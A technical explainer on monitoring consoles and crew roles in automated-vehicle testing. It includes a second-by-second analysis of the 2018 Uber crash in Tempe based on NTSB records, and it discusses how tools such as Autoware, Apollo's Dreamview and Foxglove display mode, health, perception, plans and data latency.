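# Operator Monitoring Consoles for Automated Driving Systems: Display, Logging and the Co-Driver's Task

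## The co-driver's job and how it differs from the safety driver's

An operator monitoring console is a laptop, tablet or fixed screen in an automated test vehicle that shows what the driving software detects and what it is about to do. The co-driver, who usually sits in the front passenger seat, uses the console to follow the software and mark events for engineers to study later. The safety driver sits behind the wheel and must watch the road and take control when necessary. Developers put both in the car because prototype software makes mistakes, sometimes without warning, and because a private test track reproduces only a small part of what happens in real traffic.

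### How an automated driving system works

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. It repeats six steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) sense the surroundings. The software locates the car, typically by comparing satellite positioning and sensor data with a detailed map. It classifies nearby objects, such as cyclists, parked vans and traffic cones, and predicts where the moving ones will be over the next few seconds. It then plans a path and speed, and follows them by controlling the steering, motor and brakes.

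Suppose a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van. A human driver expects the cyclist to swing out. For the ADS to leave room, the sensors have to pick up the cyclist, the classification has to be right, and the prediction has to include the swing. An error at an early step carries through to the later ones: if the software labels the cyclist as a fixed object, it will predict no movement, and the planned path will run straight through the space the cyclist is about to enter. The safety driver may notice nothing until the car fails to slow down. On a console the wrong label can be visible earlier, which is the basic argument for having somebody watch one. (Some developers now train a single neural network to do several of the steps at once, and then there are fewer intermediate results to display.)

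SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the technology only supports a driver, who still does part of the driving and supervises the rest. An ADS begins at Level 3, where the system drives but a person must take over on request. If something fails, a Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe state without that person's help, usually by stopping. It only has to do this within certain limits, while a Level 5 system has no such limits. The level describes what the engineers intend the finished product to do. Nobody can yet rely on a prototype Level 4 taxi to do that, so the test car carries a safety driver even though the finished car will not.

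Those limits make up the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which the engineers designed the system. The ODD of a campus shuttle might be a few private roads, in daylight and dry weather, at under 25 km/h. If it starts to rain, the shuttle is outside its ODD, even if it keeps driving.

A disengagement is any change from automated to manual control, whether the system or a person starts it. California's test regulations limit the word to cases where the technology has failed or where safety requires the test driver to take over at once. People also commonly call it a disengagement when crews switch the system off for a rest break or at the end of a planned test. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under an SAE affiliate, avoids the word in its guidance for test crews because it found it too ambiguous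 (AVSC, 2019).

### Two seats, two kinds of authority

*Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), from the British transport research company TRL, gives a fairly full account of both jobs. The researchers wanted to know how a trial could move both people out of the car, so they first had to establish what each does there. They read the trial rules of several countries, collected duties from job adverts and held 17 interviews of about an hour each. Fourteen of the interviewees were in Britain, so the findings lean towards British practice around 2021. Only about a third worked for ADS developers or organisations that run trials, so some findings are the opinions of people who are close to this work but not directly involved in it.

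The safety driver has the steering wheel, the pedals and final responsibility. The driver needs a licence for the class of vehicle, supervises the car in both manual and automated mode, and must take full control when the car puts anyone at risk. AVSC summarizes the job as anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. National rules differ on how much attention the job requires. Britain and Belgium expected the safety driver to keep a normal driving posture and stay alert throughout. German law, as Kalaiyarasan and colleagues describe it, required the driver to take control immediately when needed but did not demand constant concentration, though a driver probably could not reliably take over that quickly without it.

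The co-driver has more tasks than the safety driver, and they are more varied. According to the job adverts, the co-driver monitors the vehicle's behaviour through software, starts and stops the recording of sensor data, marks the data, does minor debugging, keeps track of where the vehicle is, and tells the safety driver about the surroundings. Engineers may also want to hear how the ride felt. The interviewees added looking after passengers, checking for signs of a cyberattack, and repairing the vehicle if it breaks down during a trial. Most of these tasks would otherwise take the safety driver's eyes or mind off the road, and the interviewees saw preventing that as the main purpose of the role.

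The co-driver and safety driver differ more in their authority than in their tasks. The interviewees allowed the co-driver to disengage the ADS in an emergency but not to drive, and some called it bad practice for the co-driver to take over driving at all. In their own summary, Kalaiyarasan and colleagues limit the exception to emergencies in which the safety driver is incapacitated, when the co-driver presses a button to stop the car. They give no reason for the rule, but a likely one is that if two people might both reach for the controls, neither can be sure who is driving. Most cars also have no steering controls on the passenger's side.

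The researchers list training in *how* to stop the car among the co-driver's requirements, but not training in *when* to intervene, which for them includes detecting deviations from expected behaviour. The omission may be an accident of wording, since the same line of their comparison also covers taking full control of the car, which the co-driver does not do. Still, spotting odd behaviour is a large part of the console's purpose, and a training plan copied from their list would leave it out.

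The job has many names. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues use "Test Assistant" and also record "Autonomy Control System Operator" and "Software/Test Engineer". AVSC uses "co-driver" and lists assistant driver, technician and engineer as alternatives. "Event tagger" and "software operator" are informal labels that each describe one part of the work. Some crews call the role the "right seat", although in right-hand-drive countries such as Britain and Japan the co-driver sits on the left.

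The co-driver's job does not always belong to one person. Adverts for American safety drivers describe teams whose members alternate between driving and watching the software, so the morning's co-driver may drive in the afternoon. Elsewhere the co-driver is an engineer who never drives the test car, or a trainee. All three can do the job, but they will notice different things on the screen and may not be equally ready to contradict the safety driver.

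### What the guidance asks of a crew

AVSC recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing, which it defines as the stage when developers demonstrate a prototype in its working environment. The second person monitors the systems and the surroundings so that the safety driver can concentrate on safety. The consortium wants each crew member to know who is responsible for what, but adds that any of them must be free to raise a concern. Conversation should stay on the safe operation of the vehicle.

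Much of the remaining guidance concerns attention. The baseline is a 15-minute break for every two hours of ADS operation, which developers should adjust for road difficulty and system maturity. Companies should set written limits on both crew members' working hours. Neither may use a personal phone while the ADS is driving, although the co-driver may use the test equipment. Before a trip, operations staff brief the crew on software changes and known limitations. Afterwards, the crew reports anomalies, and someone documents every unplanned intervention.

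Most of the detailed requirements apply only to the safety driver. AVSC asks for three years' driving experience, a clean recent record, a drug screen and a driving assessment. It also recommends an in-car system that checks where the safety driver is looking and whether their hands are near the wheel. It recommends no such check on the co-driver, so a developer could follow this guidance and still have no record of whether anyone was looking at the console.

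AVSC recommends a two-person crew for early-stage testing but gives no criterion for when that stage ends. In the same guidance, it warns that test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, so the second person may leave just as the driver's task gets harder. AVSC partly addresses this by saying that driver monitoring may matter more as the technology matures. Uber, for example, had already gone from two operators to one before its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

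SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018) incorporates the AVSC material into an SAE recommended practice. The December 2020 edition is still current. It applies to prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 with a safety driver in the car, whereas the AVSC document applies only to Levels 4 and 5. SAE International recommends that novice testers work alongside experienced ones and that managers explain any update that affects how the vehicle performs. Before anyone tunes the ADS software live on the road, a qualified person must judge that the change poses no unacceptable risk. This requirement matters for a co-driver whose duties include minor debugging, because the laptop that shows the software's state may also be able to change it.

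AVSC allows a trainee safety driver to begin supervised work on public roads as the co-driver. This sensibly keeps the less experienced person away from the wheel, but it also means that on some trips the person reading the console knows less than the driver about what it should show.

### With and without a safety driver

News reports tend to call anyone who watches over a robotaxi a "safety monitor", but the term covers arrangements with very different safeguards. When a co-driver sits beside a safety driver, two people are watching and one of them can steer and brake at any moment. The co-driver's narrow authority makes sense because the safety driver can drive. A lone monitor in the passenger seat has much the same authority, but the driver's seat is empty. The monitor can at most order the car to stop, and how much that helps depends on how many seconds remain before a collision.

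A remote operator is outside the car altogether and depends on video and data sent over a network. Some remote operators only assist, for example by suggesting a way round an obstruction, while the ADS goes on driving. Others steer and brake from a distance, and for them any delay in the connection is a hazard. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues compared both kinds with the crew inside the car:

| | Safety driver | Co-driver | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
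|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a licence for the vehicle class | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stays alert and ready to intervene | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes full control if the car endangers someone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Can make an emergency stop | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitors system performance through software | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logs and marks data | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bears some liability for failing to retake control | Yes | No | No | Yes |

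The remote driver's duties match the safety driver's on every line. The remote assistant does the co-driver's software and data work but has no emergency stop and is not required to be watching when something goes wrong. Remote assistance has since become an occupation with its own guidance. In August, AVSC (2026) issued a best practice for training remote assistants.

In 2021, most interviewees thought the co-driver would be easier to move out of the car than the safety driver, because the co-driver's work is less urgent. One disagreed on grounds of cost, arguing that the saving lies in removing the safety driver, since every car needs its own, while one co-driver might look after several cars. Some interviewees already considered a trial "advanced" if nobody was at the wheel and an operator sat in the passenger seat, who might intervene but did not have to be fully focused.

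### Who used which arrangement in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, came close to that description. It began in June 2025, and that October Electrek's *Tesla is trying to deceive investors into thinking it has San Francisco* described every car as carrying a safety monitor with access to a "kill switch". In January 2026 Tesla removed the monitors from a handful of cars but kept them in the passenger seat in the rest of the Texas fleet, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. At first, other cars with monitors aboard followed the cars without them, as Hurd (2026) reported that month in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*. A monitor in a following car can see the road, but can't see it from inside the robotaxi or reach the robotaxi's controls.

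The removal then spread, though it is difficult to tell from outside how quickly. By April there were around 25 driverless cars in Texas. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Austin, Dallas and Houston as "Ramping Unsupervised", which does not show how many cars still had someone on board. In late August Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, said only that the Austin fleet looked fully autonomous. The firmest figure is a minimum of 158, the number of Cybercabs that Understanding Robots counted on the Texas register later in the year. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla is very unlikely to have meant it for a safety driver.

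Waymo and Zoox carry passengers with no crew on board, so any human help has to come from outside the car. By July 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and had driven more than 270 million driverless miles. Zoox's cars in Las Vegas have no steering wheel. These passenger services don't show how either company staffs its test drives, because a developer can run driverless taxis in one city while a two-person crew tests new software in another.

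Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* notes that Tesla still had people behind the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026 because of California's rules. Tesla calls them safety drivers, but its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that these cars run on FSD (Supervised), which Tesla says needs active driver supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. Under SAE's definitions, FSD (Supervised) is driver support, so the person at the wheel is simply the driver, and J3018 does not cover the trip.

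## The Tempe crash of 2018, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car because Uber had stopped assigning a second operator about five months earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's log, video of Vasquez's face, and records from the car's tablet and her streaming account. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines these sources, and the crash is still the best-documented case of a monitored ADS failing.

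The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own driving software. It was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile (18 km) test loop, on a dry road with street lighting and a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. Uber's cars had driven this loop about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the ADS engaged. The ADS logged no sensor or system fault on the trip. It misread the scene while working as designed, and nothing alerted Vasquez until the last fifth of a second. Until then it was a silent failure, an ADS error without warning.

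### From a label to a predicted path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how the software predicted the movement of objects. The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, bicyclist, pedestrian or "other", and this class determined the object's goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then predicted a path from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

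Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history and predicted its path as if it had only just appeared. Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept changing her class and each time ignored her earlier positions.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk where she was crossing, because Uber had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. That is probably too strong, because the NTSB also describes how the software handled pedestrians it had recognised away from crosswalks. It assigned them no goal, but could still predict a crossing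 from their speed if the label stayed the same for long enough.

### Three timelines

Vasquez's tablet showed the route and the car's movement along it. A full perception display would have shown every detected object with its label and predicted path, along with the car's own planned path. The car had no such display, so the last column of the table is an inference about what a co-driver could have seen on one.

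| Seconds before impact | ADS | Warning | Operator | Full perception display (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 m ahead; label "vehicle", no predicted path | None | Looking down, since about 6 s | A vehicle marker to the left, where the road has only a person with a bicycle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; label "other", stationary | None | Looking down | A new label on an object that seems to stand still |
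| 4.2 | Label "vehicle", stationary | None | Looking down | A stopped vehicle that does not exist |
| 3.9 | Label "vehicle", moving along the next lane | None | Looking down | A predicted path parallel to the car's, while the person walks across |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | None | Looking down | Label and predicted path flickering |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Label "bicycle", first stationary, then moving along the next lane | None | Looking down | A third label, and again a parallel path |
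| 1.5 | Label "other", stationary, partly in the car's lane; ADS plans to steer round it | None | Looking down | An object in the lane and a planned path bending to the right |
| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", fully in the car's path; no room left to steer round; ADS recognises an emergency | None | Looks up at about 1 s | A collision course |
| 0.2 | ADS plans a gradual slowdown | Sound | Looking at the road | No time left to use anything on the screen |
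| 0.02 | ADS disengages | Sound already given | Steers left | As above |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

### What a co-driver could have made of it

A vehicle marker in a traffic lane looks ordinary, so a co-driver would have had to compare the screen with the road to notice the first wrong label. From 3.9 seconds, that comparison would have shown the error more clearly, because the screen would have shown something travelling alongside the car while the person outside was walking towards the car's lane.

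The repeated label changes that followed are the most conspicuous cue in the log. How much they would have helped a co-driver depends on how often labels changed harmlessly on other drives, and the NTSB gives no figure. A co-driver who had already seen many such changes that evening might have ignored them.

The ADS planned a right turn at the next junction, and 3.6 seconds before impact it generated a plan to slow down for the turn. The speed then fell from nearly 45 mph to about 43. Anyone watching the planned speed could have mistaken the slowing for a response to the object ahead, unless the display also gave the reason for it.

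Camera video on a console would have been a poor substitute for looking through the windscreen. In the recordings from both forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible, shoes first, only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video shows. The lidar and radar detected her more than three seconds before she appeared on camera, so a console with object markers could have drawn attention to her much sooner than one with video alone.

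The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* from May 2018 contains the closest thing to a picture of such a display, one frame from a playback of the system's data. It shows distance bands, lane centres and the car's path about 1.3 seconds before impact, too late for a co-driver to have done much with the information.

### One second of action suppression

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. Uber called this delay action suppression. It had added the delay to avoid needless violent manoeuvres on public roads, because the prototype sometimes detected hazards that weren't there.

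That worry is reasonable with immature software, but Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, and the car did not signal when it began. Afterwards, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Published accounts differ on whether and when the system warned the operator. According to the preliminary report, the system was not designed to alert her, while IEEE Spectrum reported that it alerted her as soon as suppression began. According to the NTSB's final report, which supersedes both, the system was silent from 1.2 seconds before impact until it sounded an alert at 0.2 seconds. Investigators could not tell whether the slowdown had started before Vasquez took the wheel because of a communication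 delay.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from her when the ADS recognised the emergency. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m, so full braking might just have been enough. But the software's limits let braking build up only slowly. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed action suppression and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 m/s³ to 20.

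The unmodified Volvo might have done better. It came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was engaged. The two sets of radar could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which made the results look better, but Thatcham Research in Britain got similar results in a closed-course test, where a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

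Uber simulated the crash using its software from September 2018, which kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and accounted for the possibility of jaywalking. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that software changes could have prevented the crash, though Uber had already studied the crash closely before running the test.

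### Where the operator was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive, the cabin camera recorded Vasquez taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. The car then spent 39 minutes on public roads, moving for 31.5 of them. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of that time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue.

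In the nearly three minutes before the impact, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact. In those five seconds the car covered roughly 100 m.

Police analysed the video separately and found that her eyes returned to the road only half a second before impact (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*). They counted 204 downward looks during the trip, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, and the car covered 3.67 of 11.8 miles during those looks. That is 31% of the distance, close to the NTSB's figure for the share of moving time. Whether she looked up half a second or one second before impact makes little practical difference,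 since she could not have stopped the car in either time.

### The dispute over the console

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the ADS interface and had not been using either of her phones before the crash. She said her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat.

The records contradict much of this. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive, from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed 'The Voice' just before deadly Arizona crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) identifies it as the talent show *The Voice*, on Hulu. The tablet logged her last interaction 19 minutes before impact, when the ADS disengaged and she took over, tagged the event and re-engaged the ADS. After that, the tablet showed nothing that needed her input.

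A log of touches can't show whether Vasquez was reading the screen, so the direction of her gaze is better evidence. Police found that all 204 looks went to the same place on the lower console, near her right knee. That location is consistent with a phone but not with the tablet, which was mounted over Volvo's own central screen. It doesn't establish what was on the phone. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors expert Marc Green reports that Vasquez said she was using the messaging app Slack to communicate with Uber's base as part of her job. Even if she had been studying the tablet, it would have shown her the route and the car's position, but not Herzberg.

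It is also unclear how much attention Uber wanted operators to give the tablet. The NTSB's preliminary report listed monitoring the tablet's diagnostic messages among operators' duties. An unnamed Uber spokesperson contradicted this the day the report came out, according to Phoenix New Times' *NTSB Report Suggests Uber’s Backup Driver More at Fault Than Car*, saying that Uber did not train operators to look at diagnostics while the car was moving or require them to do anything with the information. Uber had an interest in saying so, because otherwise it had been asking a lone driver to look away from the road.

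The final report lies somewhere between the two. It says operators had to monitor the ADS and use the tablet to report anything unusual, but it does not list reading diagnostics as a duty. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that they had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake at all times. A lone operator could not follow that rule while tapping a screen, so the job's requirements partly conflicted.

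### How long an attentive driver had

The car's operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. But the car was finishing a curve at that moment, and the NTSB accepted that drivers in a curve seldom look far outside their own lane. It therefore also calculated the available time from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the curve 74 m away and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. With maximum braking, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking, depending on the starting point.

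The lower figure seems conservative. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground per second than one at full speed. Calculating from distance instead gives about 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve.

Green argues that some normal drivers would still have hit Herzberg. It was dark, she was far from a junction, and people who have supervised a reliable system for a long time respond more slowly. In the police visibility test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m, but he was travelling at 5 mph and knew what he was looking for. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but not that a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her in time. The NTSB wrote that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

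A co-driver would have had a smaller margin, because a spoken warning also takes time. By the NTSB's figures, the safety driver had to be braking by about two seconds before impact. A co-driver who waited for the label to stop flickering, 2.7 seconds before impact, would have left about 0.7 seconds for both the call-out and the driver's reaction.

### Probable cause

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it blamed all three on a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight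 of testing. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, mechanical defects and any gap in Vasquez's knowledge of the ADS.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, which was left to the courts. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to one count of endangerment. She received three years' probation, according to Techyes' *Uber self driving fatal crash safety driver plead guilty*.

Green finds the probable cause hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own statement that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. He suspects that the agency followed an old convention of calling the last event before an accident its "probable cause" and anything earlier a contributing factor. If so, the ranking reflects order in time more than importance, and it places Vasquez above Uber even though the company had months to prevent the crash and she had seconds.

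This is a persuasive criticism of the label, but a weaker excuse for looking away from the road for 26.5 seconds at a stretch. Green also argues that Vasquez could expect a timely request to take over, as with a Level 3 system. But Uber was aiming for Level 4, and safety drivers can't count on a prototype to alert them when they need to take over.

His case against Uber is stronger. The company had cabin video of its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it used this to identify 18 who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But Uber said its managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at her video before the crash.

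## What the console shows and when it should interrupt

A fuller console than Uber's tablet shows four things: the mode (who or what is driving), the health of the sensors and software, the system's perception of its surroundings, and its plan for the next few seconds. A normal reading for one is weak evidence that the others are normal. In Tempe, the ADS was engaged and had logged no fault, but its perception was wrong.

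Several tools that a co-driver might use have public documentation. Autoware and Baidu's Apollo are open-source driving software. Engineers often view Autoware's output in RViz, the 3D viewer of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robotics software. ROS programs exchange messages on named channels called topics, and a viewer draws the messages from the topics its user selects. Apollo's own console, Dreamview, runs in a web browser. Foxglove is a commercial viewer for live and recorded robot data.

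### Mode

A mode display has to distinguish at least four ADS states: ready but not driving, engaged, degraded (still in control, but with reduced function or bringing the car to a stop after a fault), and off while a person drives.

Autoware reports these facts in several places. According to Autoware's *Operation mode*, one field gives the selected mode: stop, autonomous, local (a person nearby drives with a device such as a joystick) or remote. A separate flag shows whether Autoware controls the vehicle at all. The selected mode applies only if Autoware has control, so a console that showed only the mode field could read "autonomous" while the safety driver was steering. Other flags show which modes are currently available. "Autonomous available" therefore means that autonomous mode is ready, which is easy to confuse with autonomous mode being engaged. Autoware reports failure responses,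 such as an automatic safe stop, in a separate part of its interface.

Changing mode also takes time. Autoware cannot always guarantee safety during the change, for example if someone switches to autonomous mode while the car is speeding. A transition flag stays on until the change is complete, and whoever requested the change must keep the car safe until then. If the change fails, the software goes back to the previous mode. If the co-driver calls out "engaged" when the button is pressed, before the flag clears, the safety driver could let go too early.

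A correct mode display confirms whose commands the vehicle is following, but not that the ADS can handle the road ahead or that the vehicle is still inside its ODD, unless the developer has built in a check for that.

### Health

Health information covers the sensors, the car's estimate of its own location, computing delay and the recording. Autoware's *Diagnostics* arranges the checks as a graph, in which each function depends on those below it. In its example, a camera fault puts the camera into an error state, followed by the perception module that depends on it and then the autonomous mode that depends on perception. The lidar, localisation and vehicle interface stay normal. A co-driver who sees that the autonomous mode is unavailable can trace the errors down the graph to the camera.

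Someone who also has to watch the road can miss a short fault. Autoware can latch an error, which keeps it on display after the fault has ended. With a latch time of one second, a half-second fault clears by itself, but a fault of one and a half seconds stays on display until someone resets it. Because a latched error may describe a fault that has already ended, the interface gives the current level separately.

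RViz can draw the car's estimated positions with their statistical uncertainty, using a plugin described in ROS Index's *autoware_localization_rviz_plugin*. A small uncertainty does not guarantee an accurate position, because the estimate may have settled on the wrong place. Similarly, a recording light shows that the recorder has started, but a growing file and falling disk space are better evidence that it is saving anything.

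A clean health panel means only that the checks found none of the faults they look for. For example, a camera with mud on its lens can still deliver images on schedule. ROS developers disagree about how much weight such a panel should carry. In the forum thread *Additional levels in DiagnosticStatus*, one view is that ROS diagnostics exist to give people a visible status and a long-term hardware record, and were never a safety system. The opposing view is that any software controlling a robot becomes part of its safety system, so labels such as "OK" and "Error" mislead if they aren't meant as safety judgments. The first view is safer for a co-driver to adopt, because the panel can miss faults.

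### Perception

A perception display shows the objects the software has detected. Apollo's *Dreamview Usage Table*, which describes an older release, lists four types: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and unknown. One arrow shows each object's direction and speed of movement, another shows its heading, and lines show its predicted path. Yellow text beside the object gives its distance, speed and tracking ID, the number the software uses to recognise the same object from one moment to the next. If the ID changes while the object is clearly still there, the software has probably lost track of it and started tracking it as a new object.

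An object on the screen means that the software has registered something of that class at that position, but the drawing may look more certain than the data behind it. One RViz plugin, according to its ROS Index entry, draws cars as a stock sedan or SUV, chosen by the ratio of height to length. The windows and wheels come from a file, so they don't show that the sensors detected a car in that much detail.

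Empty space on the display is harder to interpret, because the road may be clear, the software may have missed something, or someone may have turned off the display of that kind of object. Dreamview has a menu for switching visual elements on and off, so a co-driver should check the settings before the trip. During the trip, the co-driver can only tell a clear lane from a missed pedestrian by looking through the windscreen.

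### Plan

Dreamview draws the planned path as a green band and the suggested route as a red line. When the ADS plans to stop, a virtual fence appears across the road with an icon for the reason, such as a pedestrian crossing, a red light or a vehicle in front. An orange zone marks an area the car will steer around. Autoware also gives its reasons for stopping, slowing or steering, and the RViz plugin in ROS Index's *autoware_planning_rviz_plugin* also shows the maximum speed.

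The reasons are worth the screen space: without one, the slowdown for a turn in Tempe would have been easy to misread.

A plan display shows what the software plans to do, given the objects it has detected. If the software has missed someone standing in the lane, the display shows the same smooth green band as it would for an empty lane. The display also does not prove that the car will carry out the plan, which depends on the control software, the brakes and the grip of the road. Comparing planned speed with actual speed gives some evidence of whether the car is following the plan.

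### From the sensor to the screen

Everything on the console appears after a delay, which depends on the route the data takes. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* describes this route in detail. When a lidar scans a parked van, for example, the scan carries a time stamp. Autoware cleans the points, merges them with those from other lidars and matches any objects it detects to earlier detections, then moves on to prediction, planning and control. A viewer receives copies of some of the messages passed between these steps, decodes them and draws them.

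Each step takes time, and a message may also have to wait for the next step's cycle to start. In measurements from 2023, detection, prediction and planning each updated about 10 times a second, so a message could wait up to about a tenth of a second for any one of them. Localisation updated 50 times a second and control 33 times. Autoware reports these measurements for one tutorial set-up, and other cars will differ.

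The error in the displayed distance is the closing speed multiplied by the delay. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car covers 6 m in 300 ms, so a stationary van shown 30 m ahead is actually 24 m ahead. For an oncoming car at the same speed, the gap closes twice as fast and the error is 12 m. A slightly late display is still useful for spotting a wrong label, because the label is still wrong 300 ms later, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the car will stop in time.

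Some Autoware configurations compensate for delay by moving each tracked object to where it should be by now. This usually brings the picture closer to the present, but the position on the screen is then partly a prediction. If a pedestrian has just stopped walking, the marker may keep moving for a moment.

The viewer can also cause confusion. According to Foxglove's *3D panel*, the panel draws the latest message on each topic and places it according to the message's own time stamp, regardless of when it arrived. One picture may therefore combine a recent position for the car with older objects and a still older camera image. In Foxglove 2.52.0, users can choose which topics must line up in time before the panel draws them, but those topics then have to wait for the slowest one.

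Most people will notice if the whole display freezes while the car is moving. A partial freeze is more dangerous because the map keeps scrolling, so the display appears to be working. In ROS, each drawn shape has a lifetime after which the viewer should delete it. A shape with a lifetime of zero never expires, so it stays on screen if the detection software crashes. Even a short lifetime may not prevent this. A GitLab bug report, *Some of the BoundingBox markers from object_collision_estimator remains in RVIZ*, describes green boxes that stayed on screen during a demonstration although their lifetime was 0.1 seconds. The suggested workaround was to delete every marker before drawing new ones. That removes the old shapes, but if the data stops just after a deletion, the road looks clear to the co-driver. It is better to leave the last objects on screen and clearly mark them as old.

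A delay in what the console shows is also a separate fault from a delay in the car's response. In an older Autoware document, TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops the software, links the delay from sensor to vehicle with the distance the car travels before it brakes. A delay between the software and the console misleads the crew but doesn't change that distance. The picture can also be up to date while the brake commands are late, because the viewer copies its data before the software's last steps.

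### Heartbeats and data age

A heartbeat is a small message sent at regular intervals, so that its absence reveals a broken connection. Autoware's *Heartbeat* arrives 10 times a second with a time stamp and a sequence number. If the number jumps from 41 to 44, two messages are missing. If 44 arrives before 43, the messages are out of order, and an old time stamp means the message was delayed. The counter restarts after 65,535, about every 1 hour 49 minutes at this rate, and a console that mistook the restart for lost data would raise a false alarm each time.

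Heartbeats show little more than that the connection is working. A contributor to the ROS forum thread *Add Heartbeat message type* points out that they continue even when a sensor is blocked or processing is faulty. They do catch cases where a lidar stops sending data because it has overheated or the network has failed.

The console also needs a rule for components that stop sending messages. Foxglove's *Diagnostics (ROS)* sorts components into OK, warning, error and stale, and a component becomes stale if no message arrives within a time the user sets. Without the stale category, a component that failed after reporting OK would still be shown as OK.

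Data age is the time since the sensor took its measurement. People easily confuse it with the interval between messages. Dreamview's "Module Delay", despite its name, is the interval between two messages on a topic. A module that publishes every 100 ms using data that is a second old has a Module Delay of 100 ms and a data age of one second. Foxglove shows the time of a live source in its top bar. A co-driver can compare this with a clock, but a single time for the whole scene doesn't show whether one topic has fallen behind.

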